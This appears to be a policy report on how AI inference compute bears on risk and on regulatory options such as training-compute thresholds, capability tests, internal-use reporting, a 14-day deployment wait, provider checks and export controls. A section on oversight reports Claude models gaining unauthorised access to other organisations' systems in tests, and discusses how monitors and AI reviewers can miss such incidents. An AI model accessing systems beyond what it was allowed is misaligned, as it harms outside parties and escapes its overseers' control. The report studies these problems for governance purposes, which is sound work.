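In an attack with many steps that must all succeed, the model's ability matters much more than the amount of inference. A model that succeeds at 30% of steps will almost certainly fail even if someone runs it a million times. Raising its success rate to 50% helps far more than another million attempts.

Attackers are much more likely to succeed if they can save their progress. If they can tell whether each step worked and repeat only the failures, a 30% success rate per step means an average of about 3.3 tries per step, or 67 for a 20-step attack. Hacking often provides this feedback. Laboratory work on a pathogen provides it slowly and uses up materials, so cheap inference helps less there. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks success on hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty, from novice to expert. Extra attempts should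 help most at the levels where a model already succeeds occasionally.

Defenders can also learn from failed attempts. A bank that notices 99 failed break-ins can block the hundredth, and the model's provider can close the attacker's account, unless the attacker is running an open model on rented or stolen chips.

The total number of tokens is a poor measure of danger because most inference is harmless. The attack on 1,000 targets uses 50 billion tokens, which Google was serving every 42 seconds in May 2026. AI research can also use relatively few tokens. If 1,000 researchers each used $940 of inference a day, the lowest average consistent with OpenAI's figures, they would process about 35 trillion tokens a month at the same price per token, or about 1% of Google's total. A rule triggered by total tokens would apply to search summaries long before it applied to the attack or the research.

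### More work than people can check

An action that happens once in 100 million sessions is unlikely to occur in a year when a company runs ten million sessions. If the company runs a billion, it should expect about ten such actions from the same model. With more sessions, people also have less time to check each one.

Anthropic ran into this problem after Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026), the company first used agents to search about 141,000 transcripts. The search found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts from sessions that also had internet access. Staff noticed the omission only while gathering transcripts to share with METR, and then found a fourth incident.

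Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those, finding the same four incidents and no others as serious. At five minutes per transcript, about 380 people would need a year to read the 9.2 million, and about 20,000 would need a year to read all 481 million. If each incident occupied one transcript, reading 10,000 at random would have given about a one in 12,000 chance of seeing any of the four.

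The number of runs was not the only cause. All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error connected it to the real internet. A better setup would have prevented the incidents no matter how many tests were run.

AI reviewers can keep up with the volume, but they may share the weaknesses of the agents they review. If a model can't detect a certain kind of mistake, using more copies of it as reviewers won't help. People therefore still need to test the reviewers, for example by planting known faults in the agents' transcripts and counting how many the reviewers find.

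Running a model more can also make research results less reliable. Suppose 100 agents each propose a useless training method, and the scores vary only by chance. On average, the best of the 100 will score about 2.5 standard deviations above the true value, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. A developer who picks the winner without repeating the test will adopt a method that does nothing. The fishing for good scores in Epoch AI's test is a small example of this problem.

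Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's argument that, as of July 2026, its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested. Their review was light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

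If limited capability is the main protection, the next model could remove it even if Anthropic ran no more agents than before. That is a reason to monitor what models can do, which training-compute thresholds try to approximate. But the consequences would also depend on where the new model ran and how closely people watched it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates catastrophic harm of this kind as less likely in customers' use than in Anthropic's internal use.

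### What a training threshold would cover

| Risk | Would a training threshold cover it? | When |
|---|---|---|
| Agents speed up a developer's research | Partly. It can bring the developer under the law, but takes no account of how many agents the developer runs | In California, from the first training run above the threshold. In the EU, only once the model is on the market |
| Attackers buy many attempts | Only if the model they use is above the threshold | Before attempts become cheap, if the ability first appears in such a model |
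| Agents do more work than people can check | No | Only after something goes wrong, through incident reports |

Defenders could get useful warning of misuse. If an attack is profitable only once attempts cost a thousandth of what they did when the ability first appeared, and prices fall 13-fold a year, defenders have about 2.7 years. They get no such warning if the ability first appears in a model below the threshold, which seems more likely given Kaplan's disclosure about Claude.

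For internal research, California's revenue test matters as well as its training threshold. A developer with revenue below the cutoff does not have to send the state regular assessments of internal use, however many agents it runs. Ord argues that such gaps arise because training thresholds regulate dangerous objects and not dangerous uses of them. A developer that goes from running 100 agents to 100,000 on the same model has not changed the object, so the threshold adds no new duty.

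## Policy options that take inference into account

The simplest way to cover a developer that runs many agents would be to add the compute used after release to the compute used in training. Ord considered this in his first paper and expected serious problems, because the total would depend on how people use a model as well as on the model itself. A harmless model could exceed the threshold just by becoming popular. Most proposals therefore deal with inference in other ways, and they differ in what has to be measured and who has to measure it.

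| Option | What somebody measures | Who measures it |
|---|---|---|
| Lower training threshold for some models | Training compute, and whether the training prepared the model for long inference | The developer |
| Thresholds on tested capability | Success on dangerous tasks at a stated token budget | The developer or an outside evaluator |
| Duties on companies | Revenue or research spending | The company's accountants |
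| Rules on internal use | Chip-hours by purpose, or when research use begins | The developer, with outside auditors |
| Customer checks | Customers' identities and how much compute they use | Cloud and model providers |
| Export controls | Chip specifications and buyers | Chip makers and governments |

### A lower threshold for some models

In his second paper, Ord suggests adding a lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP of pre-training, for models that developers have also trained to benefit from heavy inference. This would bring in models like DeepSeek-R1, at about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Developers would count their own compute, as they do now, so the rule would not reduce users' privacy.

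The burden would fall on smaller developers. By Epoch AI's cost formula, 10^24 FLOP costs about $1 million to $6 million, which many start-ups can afford, so the duties would have to be light. Ord also warns that the rule would be more complicated and would blur the clear line that makes current thresholds workable. The extra condition will exclude fewer models as training for long reasoning becomes routine. If nearly every new model meets it, the rule becomes a plain threshold of 10^24 FLOP. Better algorithms would let a developer match a 10^24 FLOP model with about 6 × 10^22 FLOP three years later. The rule would also not depend on how many copies a developer runs.

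### Thresholds on tested capability

Regulators could instead base duties on what a model can do in tests. Ord suggests testing models on specific tasks with a large inference budget, and Caparelli Piochi also proposes tests that account for the budget. The EU could do this because the Commission can designate a model based on its capabilities, and the AI Act's code of practice already requires developers to account for inference compute. Ord believes California could not do this under SB 53.

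An evaluator can run the same test at several token budgets and extend the trend to larger ones. Suppose a model completes 20% of a set of hacking tasks with 10 million tokens per attempt and 30% with 40 million. That is a gain of 5 percentage points per doubling, similar to the steady gains that the UK AI Security Institute found. A regulator worried about attackers who can use 640 million tokens per attempt would then estimate a success rate of 50%. The estimate would be too high if the model's gains levelled off first, and too low if someone found a better way to use the tokens.

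Inference is a small part of the cost of such tests. At the average token price used earlier, one attempt at each of the institute's 71 narrow hacking tasks, at 50 million tokens per attempt, would cost about $2,800, and ten attempts at each would cost about $28,000. Designing good tests and paying experts to judge the results would probably cost more.

These tests could identify a capable model whatever its training compute, but only after the developer has built it and only for dangers that someone has thought to test for. Ansari points out that commercial providers' evaluation reports depend on the developer's honesty, because no provider in his review signs the results in a way outsiders can verify. Testing one agent also reveals little about the risks of running 100,000.

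In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that each developer adopt limits based partly on a different measure of capability, pre-training loss, and cross them only after reaching set milestones in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Loss doesn't reflect the gains from reinforcement learning that separated o1 and o3 from GPT-4o. It also doesn't reflect inference at deployment, so on that point a loss limit would be no better than a training-compute threshold.

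### Duties on companies

A law that applied to companies instead of models could cover everything a company does with its chips, including internal use. Ord thinks the lack of transparency about internal models strengthens the case for this approach. Companies already record their revenue and spending, so measuring them costs little and reveals nothing about users. A test based on them can also exempt small firms. Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei said many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training.

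A threshold based on research spending would cover a well-funded laboratory with no products, which California's revenue test misses. It would also count spending on experiments, which training thresholds leave out. In Denain and Wu's figures, a cutoff of $200 million a year in research compute would have included OpenAI ($5 billion) and Z.ai ($216 million) but not MiniMax ($141 million). However, companies would need common rules on what counts as research, particularly for agents that serve customers and produce training data at the same time.

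Outsiders can check such figures only roughly. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes estimates of how much compute five leading developers use for research and inference. These estimates differ from the compute each company owns because some developers rent much of their capacity.

Rules for the leading developers would also leave out much of the world's inference. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the top five developers together probably used less than half. Some of the remaining compute runs recommender systems and other software that such rules wouldn't need to cover, but some runs open models for customers of other companies. The top developers' share may grow a lot within a few years, in which case company-based rules would cover more of the compute.

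### Reporting internal use

Reports on companies' internal use of AI would address the gap that matters most for automated research. Ord reads the EU AI Act's duties as starting only at market release, but Ansari cites an analysis in which Pistillo finds that the Act also applies, with narrow exceptions, to systems used only inside a company. Even on Pistillo's reading, how the duties would apply to inference has not been worked out.

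Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out a detailed reporting system. A company would log the chip-hours of every job, with the model, the user and the purpose. It would convert the hours on different chips into one unit, sort the jobs by purpose and publish the shares, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check the result. Their invented example looks like this:

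| Use of compute | Share |
|---|---|
| Research to make models more capable | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the data also feeds into research | 2% |
| Other research | 4% |
| Checks for misuse | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

Reports like this would show when a developer moved chips from customers to its own research agents, even if it trained no new model above a threshold. If capability research rose from 64% to 74% of total compute while the total doubled, the compute used for that research would grow 2.3-fold.

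The difficulty is defining research that makes models more capable. The definition has to cover agents that write training code, and a safety project can improve a model's abilities too. Dean and Larsen admit they can't draw a clear line and would count any work with a capability benefit. They consider their basic system too weak to verify a slowdown, but argue that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%.

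Logs of internal work contain trade secrets, and logs of customers' requests contain private text. Dean and Larsen propose storing no transcripts for customers whose contracts forbid keeping data. Trade secrets have already limited what outside assessors can publish. METR reports that Anthropic described its redactions as removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This concern is reasonable, because publishing an efficient research method could speed up the race that the assessment is meant to monitor. One compromise is for evaluators to work inside the company and publish only their conclusions. Anthropic plans to have several organisations check its figures on compute allocation, AI's share of research work and the oversight of agents.

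### The 14-day wait

A government could also limit what a developer does with a new model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI improving itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. As a voluntary experiment towards the speed limit, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable.

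The wait applies regardless of a model's training compute, so it covers models below 10^26 FLOP. It doesn't reduce users' privacy, and checking compliance requires only a record of when each model began doing research. But the wait doesn't limit how many agents Anthropic runs after the two weeks, or how many older models it uses in the meantime.

The effect on the pace of research depends on how much the new model helps. If it makes research s times as fast as the previous model did, a wait of W days sets the company back by

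W × (1 − 1 ÷ s) days

METR's small trial found a 1.8-fold speed-up on one task between two Claude models released some time apart. A single new model probably speeds up research as a whole by less, perhaps 1.2-fold.

| Length of wait | Setback if research goes 1.2 times as fast | Setback if research goes 1.8 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 days | 6 days |
| 60 days | 10 days | 27 days |
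| 90 days | 15 days | 40 days |

The 60- and 90-day rows show the range Amodei recommended, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). If a developer produced a new frontier model every three months, a 90-day wait would keep its research one model behind, while a 14-day wait would barely change its schedule. Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) calls Anthropic's offer inadequate. Amodei says the company may lengthen the wait, and that even a short one stops a new model from immediately starting work on its successor.

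No competitor has to follow Anthropic's rule. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, raised this problem in September, before Anthropic announced the wait, when he told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". A law requiring all developers to wait would remove the competitive disadvantage of going first. Auditors could check compliance with the kind of logs that Dean and Larsen propose.

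### Customer checks and controls at providers

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that cloud providers' billing records already include chip types, chip-hours and how the chips are linked. It also describes a proposal by Egan and Heim for providers to add up each customer's chip-hours and give a warning at set fractions of a threshold, without looking at data or code. The revoked US executive order similarly required reports on clusters with fast links between chips and a speed above 10^20 operations per second, roughly the peak speed of 10,000 of the GB200 chips described earlier.

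These checks suit training better than inference. A customer who trains a large model rents many linked chips for weeks, but inference consists of huge numbers of small requests, often sent by software. Ord adds that inference can run across many sites and providers, which weakens customer checks, data centre monitoring and export controls. Chip-hours also measure only how much a customer runs. To learn the purpose, a regulator needs the content of the requests, which is far more intrusive than a record of a training run. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and under some customers' contracts it stores no content.

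Ansari reviewed 20 measures that could apply at the inference stage, including token counts, limits on each customer's requests, filters on output, and the ability to suspend a customer. He rated each on a four-point scale:

- **Currently deployable (15 measures).** At least one major provider already sells or uses the underlying technology.
- **Near-term (2).** The technology exists but needs two to three years of integration. One example is proof that a model ran inside a secure part of a chip.
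- **Needs research (2).** Key parts are missing, and development could take five to ten years.
- **Speculative (1).** No provider offers measurement of the energy used by each request as a tool for regulators.

The ratings rely mostly on documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon dated May 2026. Where sources conflicted, Ansari chose the more cautious rating. A second person independently rated seven of the measures and gave five of them the same rating. The agreement score was 0.74, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. It was 0.53 under a stricter method that gives no credit for near misses. Seven measures are too few to show how reliable the other thirteen ratings are.

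"Deployable" means only that the technology is in commercial use. A provider that counts tokens for billing has not necessarily shown that a government could rely on the counts. Ansari therefore asked separately how well each measure would hold up against people with different resources and roles.

| Who the measure has to work against | Measures rated adequate, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Users with few resources | 13 |
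| Users with moderate resources | 6 |
| Users with a state's resources | 3 |
| A state that runs the models itself | 0 |

In the last row, three measures are rated partly effective and 17 inadequate. Almost all of them need the company running the model to cooperate, and a state that runs its own models has no reason to cooperate. Measures at commercial providers could therefore support a domestic law but could not verify compliance with a treaty on their own. They also do not reach people who run open models on their own machines, a case the ratings don't cover.

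Rate limits are one example of how these measures can slow ordinary misuse. Anthropic's lowest paid tier allows 30,000 input tokens a minute, and its highest allows up to 10 million. If every token counted toward the limit, the 1,000-target hacking campaign in the earlier example, with its 50 billion tokens, would take more than three years on the lowest tier and three and a half days on the highest. A provider can therefore limit the burden to a few large customers by checking identities carefully before granting the higher limits.

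### Export controls on chips

Export controls act on the supply of compute, so they can limit a country's inference as well as its training. The US rules that Ansari describes, from October 2022 and October 2023, use performance thresholds to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, and related controls apply to chipmaking equipment. Ansari notes that the rules assume governments can check who uses a chip after its sale, which the rules alone don't make possible.

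A rule based only on arithmetic speed could allow the sale of chips that are good at inference. Suppose a chip has the same memory as the best chip but a quarter of its arithmetic speed. It would be slow at training but would generate output almost as fast as the best chip, because memory speed limits decode. It would suit agents particularly well because most of their input is cached. A control aimed at inference would also have to cover memory speed and size, which would affect more products.

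The controls don't intrude on individuals' privacy, but they block harmless uses along with dangerous ones and encourage other countries to make their own chips. They are also an imprecise way to limit the number of tokens. China has received about 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022, yet rough figures suggest that it may process 40% or more of the world's tokens, mostly with cheap models. Limited chips seem to have affected Chinese companies' choice of models more than the number of people they serve. A chip shortage barely hinders attackers who need only a few very long runs.

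### How forecasts could help to set limits

Any rule that includes an amount of inference needs a number, and growth in agents would soon make that number wrong. Suppose a law in 2027 places duties on every organisation that uses agents on more than 10,000 GB200 chips or the equivalent. An ordinary business using U chips today, whose use grows by a factor of g a year, reaches the limit after

ln(10,000 ÷ U) ÷ ln(g) years

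Applying the growth in compute from the scenarios gives these dates:

| Growth in agents' use of compute | Business using 1,000 chips now | Business using 100 chips now |
|---|---|---|
| Low case, 0.9 times a year | Never | Never |
| Middle case, 3 times a year | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| High case, 8 times a year | 1.1 years | 2.2 years |
| High case, if chip supply holds use to 3.4 times a year | 1.9 years | 3.8 years |

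In the middle case, a bank or retailer with 1,000 chips' worth of agents would become a regulated AI user in early 2029, even if those agents did nothing riskier than answer customers' questions. Under 8-fold growth, it would happen about a year earlier, although limited chip supply would probably slow the average business.

Lawmakers would have to revise the limit every year in the middle case and every six months in the high case to keep it from becoming more than three times as strict relative to ordinary use. A limit that needs a new act of the legislature for each change, as California's does, could not be revised that often.

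Lawmakers could instead tie the limit to a published index, such as the compute used by a typical large business. If the index used last year's data, the limit would be too low by a factor of about 3 in the middle case and 8 in the high case. A one-year forecast should be more accurate. With the errors assumed earlier, it would be within a factor of 1.9 of the actual value about 80% of the time. Three-year forecasts are too uncertain to help, since the 80% range for growth in token use runs from 22-fold to 1,000-fold.

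The effect of a limit also depends on whether it is set in tokens or in compute. The low case assumes growth below that range, with agents' token use rising 1.9-fold a year while their compute use shrinks. A token limit would then cover more businesses each year, while a compute limit would cover fewer. Ansari warns that any measure that identifies capable models by how much compute they use will weaken as efficiency improves. A regulator would therefore need to forecast compute per token as well as token use.

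Planners could supply much of this information without any data on individual users:

- **Grid operators** could report the metered load of working data centres and the connection requests for new ones, sorted by how likely each project is to go ahead.
- **Chip makers** could report quarterly shipments by country, with arithmetic speed, memory size and memory speed for each type of chip.
- **Model providers** could report tokens by type and the number of requests they refuse.

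Together, these reports would show which growth case is closest and how much inference the available chips could support, but not what the chips are being used for. Ansari notes that electricity data can reveal heavy computing at a site but can't distinguish AI training from, for example, climate simulation, and that no published study has measured how often such monitoring would raise false alarms. Some reports would be commercially sensitive, so governments might publish only regional totals.

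The California Department of Technology could use such data in its yearly recommendations on the definition of a frontier model. If each recommendation included a growth forecast and compared the previous year's forecast with the outcome, legislators could judge how long a proposed threshold would stay useful.

### Training compute as a first filter

Most of these options work better if a regulator already knows which developers to examine, and a training compute threshold is a simple way to choose them. A developer can calculate a model's training compute before paying to train it, while a rule on inference may require records of billions of requests. Testing is also expensive enough to justify limiting it to some models. If developers released 200 substantial models a year and each thorough evaluation cost $500,000, testing all of them would cost $100 million. Using a threshold to select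 20 would reduce that to $10 million.

Training compute also remains informative because the largest models benefit from extra inference too, so Ord would keep thresholds. Ansari likewise considers a threshold a useful first screen that cannot replace rules on deployment.

How well a training-compute threshold works as a filter depends on where lawmakers set it. Erben and colleagues, cited by Ansari, recommend that the EU raise its threshold to 10^26 FLOP and review it regularly. Raising it would ease the burden on smaller developers but, given Kaplan's disclosure, would also exclude most of the Claude models released in 2026. Lawmakers can reduce the risk of leaving capable models unexamined by letting a model or company fall under the rules in more than one way, as the EU does.
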